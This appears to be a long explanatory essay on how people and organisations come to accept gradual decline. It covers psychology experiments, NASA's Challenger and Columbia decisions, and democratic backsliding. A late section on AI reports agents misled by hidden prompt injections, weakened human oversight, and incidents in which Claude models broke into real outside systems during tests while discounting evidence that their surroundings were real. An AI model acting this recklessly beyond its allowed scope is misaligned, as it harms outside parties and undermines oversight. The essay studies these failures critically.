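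This is consistent with the result of Moore and colleagues, who removed nationwide changes from their data and so could not have detected a national rise in concern. But it counts against reading their result as evidence that Americans had come to accept a warming climate. People can stop finding the weather unusual and still learn from scientists or the news that the climate is changing.

Politics seems to matter more than the weather. The average share of Democrats who worry a great deal rose from 49% in 2009–2016 to 69% in the years since, while the share of Republicans fell from 15% to 11%. Differences in local weather could hardly explain such a gap. Worry was near its record high in March 2026, although more Americans thought the past winter had been colder than usual (37%) than warmer (33%).

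The weather may still have some influence. In the three years when most Americans reported an unusually warm winter (2012, 2016 and 2017), worry rose by at least five points from the year before, according to Gallup. But three winters are a small sample, and Donald Trump took office just before the 2017 poll, which may also have affected worry that year. The wider research is mixed too. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* describes a meta-analysis of 73 papers. Many of those papers, especially the ones with the best methods for establishing cause, found no link between weather and climate beliefs.

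People may have stopped tweeting about the unusual temperatures because they no longer noticed that they were unusual, or they may have noticed but no longer thought them worth mentioning. The increase in remarks about cold favours the first explanation, but only a survey that asked the same people what a normal July used to be like could settle the question. Their persistent bad mood suggests that the heat still bothered them. Some may have accepted it anyway, as someone who hates the summers in Phoenix may still think that a good job there is worth it.

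## Do people accept in small steps what they would refuse at once?

Fishers and Twitter users experienced the changes gradually, so nobody knows how they would have reacted to the same changes made all at once. Researchers can test this by bringing two groups to the same end point, one in small steps and the other in a single jump. The best-known experiment of this kind reported a large difference between the groups, but a later attempt to repeat it failed, and one of the two original authors no longer stands by the experiment.

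### Checking someone else's estimates

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, asked volunteers, mostly students, to check estimates of how much money was in a jar of pennies. Each person saw 16 photographs of a jar holding about $10, with an estimate under each. To approve an estimate, they signed a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%.

Half the volunteers saw honest estimates for ten rounds, followed by a jump to $14. The other half saw estimates that rose by 40 cents a round, passing the 10% limit in round 4 and reaching $14 in round 11. Both groups saw the same estimates in the last six rounds. Volunteers who had seen the gradual rise approved 52% of these, compared with 24% among those who had seen the jump.

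Approvers earned 4% of every estimate they approved, but the computer checked one approval in ten and fined them $5 if the estimate was too far off. Knowingly approving a $14 estimate therefore earned them 56 cents but cost them an average of 50 cents in fines, a gain of only 6 cents.

Gino and Bazerman designed these payments to resemble an auditor's. Anyone who checks another's work is in a similar position, including someone who approves an AI system's actions one at a time. The work is mostly sound, at least at first, and agreeing is easier than objecting. It is rarely checked again, and the checker has to estimate the right answer.

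Three more studies used the same task and mostly varied the pay:

| Study | People | How approvers earned money | Approved after gradual inflation | Approved after a sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | Share of approved estimates, risk of a fine | 52% | 24% |
| 2 (first two $14 rounds only) | 74 | Same | 43% | 12% |
| 3, with incentives | 73 | Same | 56% | 32% |
| 3, without incentives | 75 | Flat fee | 31% | 16% |
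| 4 | 65 | $1 for each correct decision | 19% | 3% |

Taken at face value, these results suggest that most approvers were going along with estimates they did not believe. In the second study, people stopped approving estimates after round 12 and were paid to give accurate ones of their own. These averaged $11.14 in the gradual group and $10.23 in the other, so slow inflation had only slightly raised people's sense of what was in the jar. Someone who thinks $14 is accurate to within 10% must believe the jar holds at least $12.73. Judging by the spread of the answers, only about one in ten of the gradual group believed that, yet the group had approved 43% of the $14 estimates. Approvals were also much rarer in the fourth study, where people were paid only for accuracy. The remaining gap there, 19% against 3%, is the best candidate for a real failure to notice the inflation.

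One pattern in the first study is hard to explain by a gradually moving baseline. Approvals in the gradual group jumped from 26% in round 11 to 61% in round 12, although the estimate had changed by only a cent. Approvals in the other group also jumped, from 3% to 24%. The jar may have looked emptier in the round 11 photograph.

But all of these numbers may be wrong. Many Co-Authors is a website where Francesca Gino's collaborators report what they know about the data behind their joint papers. Max Bazerman wrote there in February 2025 that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study, which did not confirm the original results, and that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims". Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman had never had the raw data. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation concluded that she had committed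 research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. The four studies are now weak evidence that gradual change affects people who check others' work, though one failed replication doesn't prove that it has no effect.

### Weak responses to slow change

Better evidence that people respond less to slow change comes from a public-goods game, in which players decide how much money to put into a shared pot. The pot benefits the whole group, but each player earns more by keeping their money. A subsidy on contributions reduces that temptation. Offerman and van der Veen (2015), in *How to subsidize contributions to public goods*, raised the subsidy either quickly or gradually. Raising it to an intermediate level had a modest effect at either speed. Raising it to a substantial level had a strong effect when done quickly, but still only a modest effect when done gradually.

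Both groups ended up with the same financial reason to contribute, so the path made a difference. However, the players were responding to a new incentive, which is different from objecting to a loss. The result also may not be due to people getting used to gradual change. People in these games tend to give more when they expect others to give more, and a sudden rise in the subsidy gives everyone reason to expect that at the same time. If this explains the result, a slow loss might draw little protest even from people who see it clearly, because there is never a moment when they all expect each other to act.

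Experiments on vision show more directly that people can miss slow changes. In 2000, the psychologist Daniel Simons and colleagues showed people photographs in which part of the scene changed over several seconds, such as an object fading away. Viewers often missed changes that would have been obvious if they had happened instantly. A sudden change creates a flicker that draws the eye to it. Without that flicker, viewers have to compare the picture with their usually sketchy memory of how it looked before.

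Gino and Bazerman suggested that people can miss a slow decline in another person's conduct much as they miss a slow change in a photograph. The analogy is loose, because the change in the photograph is over in seconds and the viewer has no reason to look away, while an auditor has last year's accounts on file and may have a financial reason not to open them.

### Small steps in one's own conduct

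Other experiments test whether a small first step makes people willing to take a larger one themselves. In 1966, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly road-safety sign in their front gardens. When this was the first request, 17% agreed, but 76% agreed if the researchers had previously asked them to display a tiny sign about safe driving. Later studies of this "foot-in-the-door" technique have usually found much smaller effects.

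*The slippery slope* (2015) applied the idea to cheating. According to figures quoted by Big Think, half of the participants cheated on problem-solving tasks for 25 cents a problem in the first round, and 60% cheated for $2.50 a problem in the last. Among people who had no chance to cheat until the last round, only about 30% did. The paper attributes the difference to moral disengagement, or finding excuses that make an act feel acceptable. But the first group had also had two rounds to learn how to cheat and to see that nothing happened to them, so the gradual increase in the stakes may not have caused the difference.

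A 2016 brain-imaging experiment examined the role of emotion in this process. Fifty-five people advised a partner on how much money was in a jar, in blocks of 60 rounds. Their lies grew when lying earned them money, but not when it cost them money. In the 25 people the researchers scanned, brain areas linked to emotion, mainly the amygdala, responded less to lying over time. The more this response weakened from one decision to the next, the more the following lie tended to grow.

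This looks like habituation, as if lying felt less bad each time. But participants could have told a big lie in the first round, and no comparison group was kept from telling small lies first, so the experiment can't show that small lies made people willing to tell larger ones. In the first experiment of *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, by contrast, dishonesty tended to decline over time. The paper suggests that the method of payment may explain the difference. The 2016 experiment paid for one randomly chosen round, whereas the newer one paid for every correct round, so its participants may have got used to the reward as well as the guilt.

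*The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, a 2017 paper by the psychologist Nils Köbis and three colleagues, found that a gradual route made serious corruption less likely. In its first study, 86 students played the heads of construction companies bidding for contracts. Some could bribe the official with a private holiday straight away. Others could start with a banquet, which bought a smaller advantage, and offer the holiday later, at the same total cost. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *When a ‘Golden Opportunity’ to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*, students were much more likely to bribe when they could offer the holiday straight away. Three further studies, two with real money at stake, gave similar results.

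The participants knew that bribery was wrong and rated the severe bribe as worse than the mild one. Scientific American's *Leaping into Corruption*, which Köbis co-wrote, suggests that people may find it easier to excuse one sin than several. A simpler explanation is that the gradual route required two decisions to bribe, which gave people two chances to refuse. If 60% of people were willing to take each step, only 36% would take both.

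The bribery result therefore applies best to people who have to carry out each step, such as officials whom a government asks to bend the rules a little further. It applies less well to people who only watch, because the next step comes whether or not they approved of the last one. The approvers in the jar experiment were watchers in this sense. If they rejected an estimate, they lost their share of it but did not stop the next one from being higher.

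### Hearing about the same wrong many times

People can also become more tolerant of a wrong that isn't getting any worse. Daniel Effron and Medha Raj reported in 2020 that people thought it less unethical to publish or share a fake news headline if they had seen it before. This happened even when the headline was labeled as false and participants did not believe it. The experiments involved about 2,600 people in total.

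Raunak Pillai, Lisa Fazio and Effron then tested the effect outside the laboratory. Over 15 days, they texted 607 American adults headlines about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. At the end, participants rated the wrongdoings they had read about as less unethical than new ones, and more repetitions generally made them more lenient. Repetition also made invented wrongdoings seem more likely to be true.

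This "moral repetition effect" is almost the reverse of generational amnesia. Young fishers on the Yangtze had never heard of the paddlefish, so they did not object to its loss. With repetition, Pillai's participants became more confident that the wrongdoing had happened but less bothered by it. This seems to happen mainly because a repeated description provokes less anger, and people judge how wrong something is partly by how angry it makes them.

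The effect also doesn't require people to lower their standards for companies in general. Each participant rated both repeated and new wrongdoings, and rated the new ones as worse. If the messages had made people more tolerant of all corporate wrongdoing, both ratings would have fallen, and this comparison would not have shown it. So the effect could explain why the tenth report of a scandal draws less anger than the first, but it is weaker evidence that people will tolerate a different scandal.

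### When violations become rare or common

In 2018, David Levari and colleagues showed that what people count as a violation can depend on how many violations they see. In their simplest experiment, people looked at hundreds of dots, ranging from purple to blue, and said whether each was blue. When the researchers made blue dots rarer, participants began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This happened even when the researchers warned them about it or paid them to be consistent.

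The same thing happened with moral judgements. Participants played members of an ethics committee who decided whether scientists could run proposed studies. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, the participants began to reject ambiguous ones that they would have allowed earlier.

When Levari and colleagues also made blue dots more common, the effect reversed, and people stopped calling some borderline dots blue. If moral categories behave in the same way, a rise in serious violations would make people stop counting minor ones as violations. But this is an extrapolation, because the reversal involved dots and the ethics experiment tested only a decrease in violations.

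This effect shifts only the edge of a category, whereas a moved baseline can make even a large departure from the original standard seem normal. People still call an obviously blue dot blue however common blue dots are, but their judgment of doubtful cases changes. Frequent outright fraud might therefore make people more tolerant of padded expenses without making the fraud itself look acceptable.

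The effect can also make people stricter. A society that has eliminated most serious abuses may start treating minor ones as serious, so someone who only counted complaints might think nothing had improved.

### When repetition makes people angrier

Repetition can also strengthen a response, which psychologists call sensitization. In a 1974 experiment, Michael Davis played the same loud tone 100 times to rats in either quiet or louder background noise. The rats startled less and less when the background was quiet but more and more when it was louder, so repetition alone did not determine whether they got used to the tone.

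People sometimes become more sensitive to each other's habits too. In 2005, Michael Cunningham and colleagues used the term "social allergens" for a partner's small annoying habits, which may hardly matter at first but provoke stronger reactions as they recur. Their evidence came from dating couples, who were free to leave and had a particular person to blame, so it may not apply to slow change in an institution.

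Having someone to blame probably matters because people draw conclusions from each step about whoever took it. Anderson, Ruisch and Pizarro (2023), in *On the Highway to Hell*, ran four studies of how people judge those who do wrong. In the first, participants thought that someone who had committed an immoral act was more likely to behave immorally in future. People who think this way may treat a second small offence as confirmation of a pattern and react more strongly to it than to the first. The steps would then accumulate in people's minds, and a small one could provoke a large reaction because of those before it.

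This should work best when one actor takes all the steps. If ten departments each hand over one small decision to a computer, nobody has a record of bad behaviour to point to. A survey experiment on sequences of democratic violations, discussed two sections later, comes closer to testing whether steps by a single leader have a cumulative effect.

### The last step or the first?

Whether people get used to small steps or add them up depends largely on whether they compare each step with the last one or with the first. In the jar experiment, someone who compares each estimate with the previous one sees a rise of 40 cents every time. Someone who compares each estimate with the first sees a rise of 40 cents in round 2, 80 cents in round 3 and $4 by round 11. If both object to any rise above $1, the first person never objects to the gradual inflation, while the second objects in round 4.

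In the moving-baseline model, *a* is how far the baseline catches up after each step. If *a* is 1, it catches up completely and people feel only the latest step, while if *a* is 0, it stays where it started and people feel the whole loss. For values in between, people who have been through several steps feel more than the latest one but less than the whole loss.

The two kinds of judge also behave differently after a sudden jump. Both object when the estimate jumps to $14. In the next round it is still about $14, so the person who compares it with the last estimate stops objecting, while the other continues. Gino and Bazerman's figures, if they can be trusted, fall between these two patterns. Approvals in the sudden-jump group rose from 3% to 37% over six rounds, so some people began to approve, but most were still refusing at the end.

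People who kept refusing may have been looking at the jar rather than remembering the first estimate. The jar held about $10 in every round, so they always had a fixed baseline in view. In many real losses of control, people have no such baseline. Residents whose council has used benefit software for ten years can't look at the old system next to the new one.

None of these experiments directly manipulates which comparison people make. A simple test would take everyone through the same small steps and remind half of them of the starting point each time. If the reminders led to many more objections, the people who weren't reminded had been losing track of the total change. If the reminders made no difference, people either already knew the total change or did not mind it, and asking them to recall the starting point would help to tell which.

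## How do organisations come to treat warning signs as normal?

Before every shuttle launch, NASA's managers and engineers followed a formal procedure to compare the damage from recent flights with the damage they had seen before. If it was no worse, or if they could explain why it was worse, they usually cleared the next flight. Each damaged shuttle that landed safely then became part of the experience they used to judge the next one. NASA was therefore comparing each flight with the last one instead of the first.

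### The seals on Challenger's boosters

Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between the segments of the shuttle's booster rockets against hot gas. According to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, expected that the gas would never touch either ring. In a 1977 test, the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed. Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, wrote that October that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He also drafted two memos of objection for his branch chief to sign, and the Commission found no reply to either.

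In December 1982, after more tests, NASA accepted that the secondary ring might not seal once the joint had opened. It moved the joint from category "1R", for parts with a backup, to category "1", for parts whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. NASA required the joint to have a backup, so managers approved a waiver in March 1983, a week before the next flight. Despite the new classification, several managers still believed that the backup would work in all but rare cases.

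Meanwhile, engineers kept finding damage after flights, and each time they found a reason to continue:

| Flight | What engineers found | Why NASA kept flying |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Thiokol blamed holes in the putty that shielded the ring |
| February 1984 | Gas had eroded primary rings in two joints | Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a test |
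| January 1985 (coldest launch so far) | Gas had got past primary rings and heated a secondary ring | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A primary ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches, and gas had eroded the ring behind it | NASA blamed a leak test at too low a pressure |

The safety margin from 1984 was only five thousandths of an inch, and the April 1985 erosion was almost twice the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, explained that the calculation applied only to an O-ring that had sealed, and this one had not. The damage was in a nozzle joint, but NASA had used similar analysis for the field joints between the booster's main segments. One of those field joints later failed on Challenger. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, told Mulloy that the nozzle result should have made the field-joint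 analysis suspect too.

The leak test probably made the erosion more common. Technicians pumped air between the rings to check the seal, which blew holes in the putty that hot gas later shot through. As NASA raised the test pressure from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damaged nozzle rings went from 12% to 56% to 88%. Thiokol and NASA knew about this effect and accepted more erosion in return for better assurance that the rings were in place, which was a real trade-off, even if they misjudged it.

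Over time, gas reached the rings more often and got further past them. The erosion did not steadily deepen, though popular accounts of the case tend to suggest it did. The deepest burn found on a primary ring in a field joint from any recovered booster was from November 1981.

After the April 1985 flight, Mulloy imposed a "launch constraint", then waived it for the next six flights and for Challenger's last. On the evening of 27 January 1986, with very cold weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53 °F, the temperature of the coldest flight so far. Thiokol's managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle lifted off the next morning at 36 °F, according to Columbia Magazine. The Presidential Commission put the temperature of the joints at 31 °F.

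The engineers had trouble proving their point, partly because of how everyone looked at the data. They compared only flights with damaged field joints, and these had happened in both warm and cool weather. The pattern appears once the undamaged flights go in as well. All four flights at 63 °F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66 °F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones is less than 1 in 250. (The Commission chose the dividing line afterwards, which makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is.)

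Thiokol also had a laboratory result from 1985 showing that O-rings regained contact more slowly in the cold. When engineers squeezed an O-ring and then pulled the metal away, the ring kept contact at 100 °F and lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75 °F. At 50 °F, it had not regained contact when they stopped the test after ten minutes. In flight, the ring had to seal within a fraction of a second.

### Did anyone break the rules?

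The Commission blamed managers for accepting more and more risk because they "got away with it last time". Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan, who came to think that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules. She studied in depth the three most controversial violations that the Commission had alleged, and found that the managers had complied with the rules in all three cases.

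Mulloy testified that each time NASA waived the launch constraint, he had to present the latest data and show that the earlier reasons for flying still held. To an outsider, the repeated waivers would look like ignoring the constraint. Vaughan found the same cycle throughout the records. Engineers reported a sign of danger, NASA formally acknowledged it, the engineers reviewed the evidence, NASA formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. The next review started from the risk that the last one had accepted.

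In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why the signs of danger did not look alarming at the time. Several flights without damage often followed a flight with damage, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Some damage seemed to have a freak cause, such as the record cold of January 1985. Later, erosion became so frequent that it seemed normal for the joint. People also gained confidence from following the rules, because they believed they had done everything possible to make the flight safe.

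She also argues that NASA's structure hid how serious the problem was, though nobody was concealing it. Senior managers depended on the project team for both the data and its interpretation. In February 1985, Mulloy took to one review an 18-page analysis of the erosion that included a warning about cold. By the time it reached the top-level review, it was a one-page chart that did not mention temperature.

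This defence has limits. NASA required project managers to report launch constraints to the next level up, and the Presidential Commission found that they had not. Headquarters also received a detailed history of the erosion in August 1985, which the Commission thought was enough to require action before the next flight. But NASA might have kept flying even if everyone had followed the rules, because the rules let reviewers use their last decision as the new standard.

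### Foam strikes before the loss of Columbia

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank hit the left wing of the shuttle Columbia. The shuttle broke apart as it returned to Earth, killing its crew of seven. NASA's specifications had allowed no debris from the critical part of the tank, but debris had hit the shuttle on its first flight in 1981, and NASA had to replace more than 300 heat-shield tiles. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), engineers said later that they would have struggled to approve that flight if they had known what would happen.

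Some of the largest pieces of foam came from the left ramp near the struts that joined the tank to the shuttle. The Board found that this ramp had shed foam on seven of the 72 flights with usable pictures, including Columbia's last. After the first case, in 1983, NASA repaired the tiles and closed the matter without fixing the foam. In 1992, a piece measuring 26 by 10 inches came off and caused the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history. One NASA office acknowledged the danger by calling it an "accepted flight risk", while another wrote that the foam loss was "not considered a flight or safety issue".

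In October 2002, two flights before the Columbia accident, foam from the same ramp damaged a booster. This time, managers did not class it as an anomaly. After Challenger, NASA had introduced the label "in-family" for problems it had already seen and analysed, so that it could concentrate on unfamiliar ones. Under this system, foam strikes got less attention the more often they happened. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA's experience base to an "elastic waistband" that stretched to fit larger deviations.

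Columbia only partly repeated Challenger. Before Challenger, booster engineers wrote a series of increasingly worried memos, but the Board found nothing similar about foam. NASA hadn't noticed two of the earlier losses from the ramp until the Board had it check its old pictures, so on those two flights it had missed the warning rather than accepted it. Engineers did worry about the strike on Columbia while the crew was still in orbit, but managers decided that it was no threat.

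NASA still stopped launches, sometimes for months, to repair cracked parts and faulty wiring that could clearly destroy a shuttle. It came to accept problems whose danger was ambiguous and which took little effort to tolerate. Replacing some tiles lengthened the time between flights, but stopping to redesign the foam would have taken far more resources, and the shuttle programme's budget and workforce had both shrunk by over 40% in a decade.

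### Drifting towards an accident without changing one's mind

Vaughan describes people who changed their view of a risk. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen thought that organisations could drift into danger even if nobody's view changed. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he pictures everyday work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. The firm goes bankrupt beyond the first, the staff have more work than they can bear beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third.

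People constantly try small variations in how they do their jobs, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules. Managers encourage the variations that save money, and staff keep the ones that save effort. Together, these pressures move the organisation away from bankruptcy and overwork, and therefore towards the limit of safe operation. Managers soon hear about an overspent budget and workers know when they are exhausted, but often nobody can tell where the safety limit is until the organisation has crossed it.

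Backup systems make that boundary harder to see. Suppose a plant has three independent defences, each of which fails one time in 100, so that all three fail together one time in a million. If staff stop maintaining one of them, the risk rises a hundredfold, to 1 in 10,000. But if the plant needs its defences 100 times a year, it will still average only one accident a century. If another team then neglects a second defence, the plant can expect an accident about once a year.

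Rasmussen's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. People responsible for cargo, passengers, scheduling and the ship's design had each tried to run their own part cheaply, and none could see how their decisions combined with everyone else's. Rasmussen thought that if one particular mistake had not triggered the accident, another probably would have.

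If Rasmussen's model is right, some obvious remedies will disappoint. When a company widens its safety margin, people may adapt and use up the extra room. A safety campaign counters the drift only while it lasts. Rasmussen preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it. He based these ideas on experience and accident reports, and did not measure how strong the pressures were or how fast any organisation drifted. His model is a plausible explanation of why standards slip in a particular direction, but it has not been tested as a way to predict when they will slip.

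### What can 24 safe flights show?

Challenger's last launch was the 25th of the shuttle programme. The previous 24 flights had ended without the loss of a shuttle. That record was compatible with a very high risk, although it sounds reassuring.

If every flight has the same chance *p* of ending in disaster, independent of the others, the chance of *n* safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that would produce such a good record only 5% of the time:

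(1 − *p*)^24 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

So the record could not rule out a risk of up to 11.7% per flight, or more than one disaster in every nine launches. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper limit at roughly 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure, which here gives 3/24, or 12.5%. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

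| Risk per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% |
| 1 in 50 | 62% |
| 1 in 20 | 29% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% |

The engineers were right to take some comfort from the safe flights, because a short clean record is good evidence against a high risk. But it is almost no help in telling a moderate risk from a small one. Someone who began by thinking that risks of 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 per flight were equally likely should have been about 91% confident in the lower figure after 24 safe flights. If they had been choosing between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, the same record should have raised their confidence in the lower figure only from 50% to 55%.

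In an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman noted that NASA's management put the risk of losing a shuttle on a given flight at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. It would take about 300,000 safe flights to support the managers' figure from the flight record alone. After Challenger, the shuttle flew safely 87 times in a row, a record still consistent with a risk as high as 3.4% per flight. Columbia was the second loss in 113 flights, a rate of 1.8%.

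This calculation assumes that all flights are equally risky. Before Challenger, no shuttle had flown with joints colder than 53 °F, so NASA would have learned little about launching at 31 °F even from a thousand safe launches in warm weather. The calculation also counts every safe landing as a flight without problems, although many shuttles came back with burnt seals, which by 1985 were plenty of evidence that something was wrong.

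### Is the idea more than hindsight?

After a shuttle has exploded, it is easy to pick out the memos that warned of it. Feynman compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board rejected the comparison as possible only in hindsight, because someone who plays Russian roulette knows that they might die. The Board's view is not independent support for Vaughan because, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, she wrote most of the chapter that contains it.

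Davies (1996) reports in *Risk in the rules* that Vaughan guarded against hindsight by spending years on documents from before the accident and only then interviewing people, because she thought the disaster would have distorted their memories. The documents prove that some people saw the danger in time. In July 1985, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned a vice-president in a memo that a joint failure could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". It is hard to tell from the documents how much weight managers should have given that memo, because that depends on how many equally worried memos described parts that never failed, and nobody seems to have counted them.

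Complicated systems always have faults, so after almost any accident investigators can find one that somebody had decided to accept. To test whether normalization of deviance causes accidents, researchers would have to compare organisations that accepted such faults with similar ones that did not, and include organisations that never had an accident. They have mostly studied disasters instead. In *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) collected work from high-risk industries and concluded that safety evaluations should consider the concept. However, they called their framework preliminary and hoped it would guide later analysis of primary data. Normalization of deviance is therefore well documented at NASA but is still a hypothesis about most other organisations.

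Organisations are also sometimes right to relax a standard. American regulators once kept most twin-engined airliners within 60 minutes of an airport, in case an engine failed. In the 1980s, they extended this to 120 and then 180 minutes for approved aircraft, because jet engines had become much more reliable. They looked at how often engines shut down in flight, not only at whether aircraft crashed. Shutdowns are far more common than crashes, so they give a much better estimate of the risk.

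NASA had a similar measure in the O-ring damage, which was getting worse. Field joints had shown one problem in the first nine flights, but problems occurred on over half of the flights from February 1984 onwards. Erosion also exceeded the maximum NASA had predicted. When an organisation has learned that something is safe, its predictions should hold and its near misses should become rarer. Neither happened with the O-rings, so by this standard NASA had not learned that they were safe.

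### Are AI companies doing the same thing?

The security researcher Johann Rehberger argued in December 2025 that AI companies are coming to treat warning signs as normal. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes his main points. AI agents, which carry out tasks such as reading email or changing files, do not follow instructions reliably, and an attacker can mislead them with instructions hidden in the material they read. Yet companies increasingly let them take consequential actions. Rehberger argues that because most of these actions go well, companies relax or skip human oversight on the grounds that "it worked last time", and mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

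He is right about the inference, and it may be even weaker for AI agents than it was for the shuttle. If an agent completes 10,000 tasks without trouble, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.03% on its failure rate per task. A firm that then runs a million similar tasks could still have 300 failures. The rule also assumes that the future resembles the past, but attackers have more reason to look for weaknesses as agents gain access to money and private data, so a year without attacks may only mean that nobody had tried very hard.

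It is less clear how many firms actually reason this way. Rehberger's essay is an expert's observation about the industry, not a survey of how companies decide when to remove human checks. A firm that drops a check after measuring how often it catches anything may be doing what the aviation regulators did. (Whether individual users and workers relax their own checking is a separate question, with better evidence, which a later section discusses.)

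Incidents at AI developers provide more direct evidence. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the AI developer Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. It found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

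These incidents were serious departures from what Anthropic wanted, but they don't by themselves show normalization, because the company disclosed them and judged the behaviour to be misaligned rather than acceptable. Normalization would occur if similar incidents kept happening without much harm and Anthropic began to treat them as an ordinary part of testing.

In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. If so, the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that more capable models will be safe, just as the shuttle's successful launches in warm weather were weak evidence that it could launch safely on a freezing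 morning.

METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a little like the 18-page analysis that reached NASA's senior managers as a single chart, although here METR, an outside reviewer, saw the fuller version and published its criticism.

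Companies have also loosened some of their own safety commitments. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* to say it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The organisers of a November 2026 statement calling Anthropic unsafe cited that decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

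Rasmussen's model fits these changes better than Vaughan's. OpenAI's clause refers to competitors, and competition can push a company to lower its standards even if its staff are as worried about the risk as ever. The companies also changed published documents, so outsiders could see the old standard and object to the new one. At NASA, the written requirements mostly stayed the same while reviewers came to accept more damage.

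Anthropic has since moved towards caution as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, whereas NASA usually stopped flying only for faults that could obviously destroy a shuttle.

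The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December 2026 that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay may therefore do little to reduce the risk, but it suggests that Anthropic's managers still see one.

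## Can a leader keep support by eroding democracy in small steps?

An elected leader who wants to escape the limits on their power can plan the order of the steps in advance, unlike NASA's managers, who never planned to accept more and more damage to the shuttle. Political scientists disagree about which order works best. In one theory, a mild start works best because voters can't yet tell what the leader intends. In another, the leader does better to begin with a shocking move and then partially retreat, because voters are relieved that it wasn't worse. In both theories, most voters remember how things used to be and dislike the erosion of democracy from beginning to end.

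### Hiding the leader's intentions

Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg (2025), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, model voters who firmly oppose authoritarian rule but do not know what kind of leader they have. The leader may be an ideologue, who wants only large changes in policy, or a closet autocrat, who wants the same changes but also wants to escape democratic control. Either might begin with a reform that widens the government's powers, such as replacing judges who keep striking down its laws. Voters see the reform and decide whether to re-elect the leader. A closet autocrat who is re-elected uses the new powers to take more.

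Grillo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Theories of Democratic Backsliding*, give a simplified version that makes it possible to calculate how much reform voters will accept. Let *r* be the size of the reform, from 0 to 1. A re-elected leader of either kind moves policy as far as the reform allows, to *r*, while a replacement would leave it at 0. Voters would like policy to be at *b*, and they think there is a probability *p* that the leader is a closet autocrat, in which case they suffer an extra loss of *r*². Their expected losses are:

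re-elect: (*r* − *b*)² + *p* × *r*²

replace: *b*²

For voters, re-electing a leader who proposes a reform of size *r* is at least as good as choosing the replacement if *r* is no more than 2*b*/(1 + *p*). Suppose voters want a modest change in policy (*b* = 0.3) and think there is a 20% chance that the leader is an autocrat (*p* = 0.2). They will accept any reform up to 0.5. An ideologue who wants as much change as possible proposes 0.5, and so does an autocrat, so voters can't tell from the proposal which one they have. If the leader turns out to be an autocrat, voters lose 0.29, about three times the 0.09 they would have lost by choosing the replacement.

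An autocrat in this model has to hold back at first, because voters would throw out anyone who proposed more than 0.5. Suspicion lowers that limit, to 0.4 if voters think the chance of an autocrat is 50%.

These voters have noticed the reform and judge it by a fixed standard. They are wrong only about its purpose, so old records, which can correct a shifted baseline, would not help them. Steady support in a poll for a leader who is weakening the courts is therefore not, on its own, evidence that voters have become used to weaker courts.

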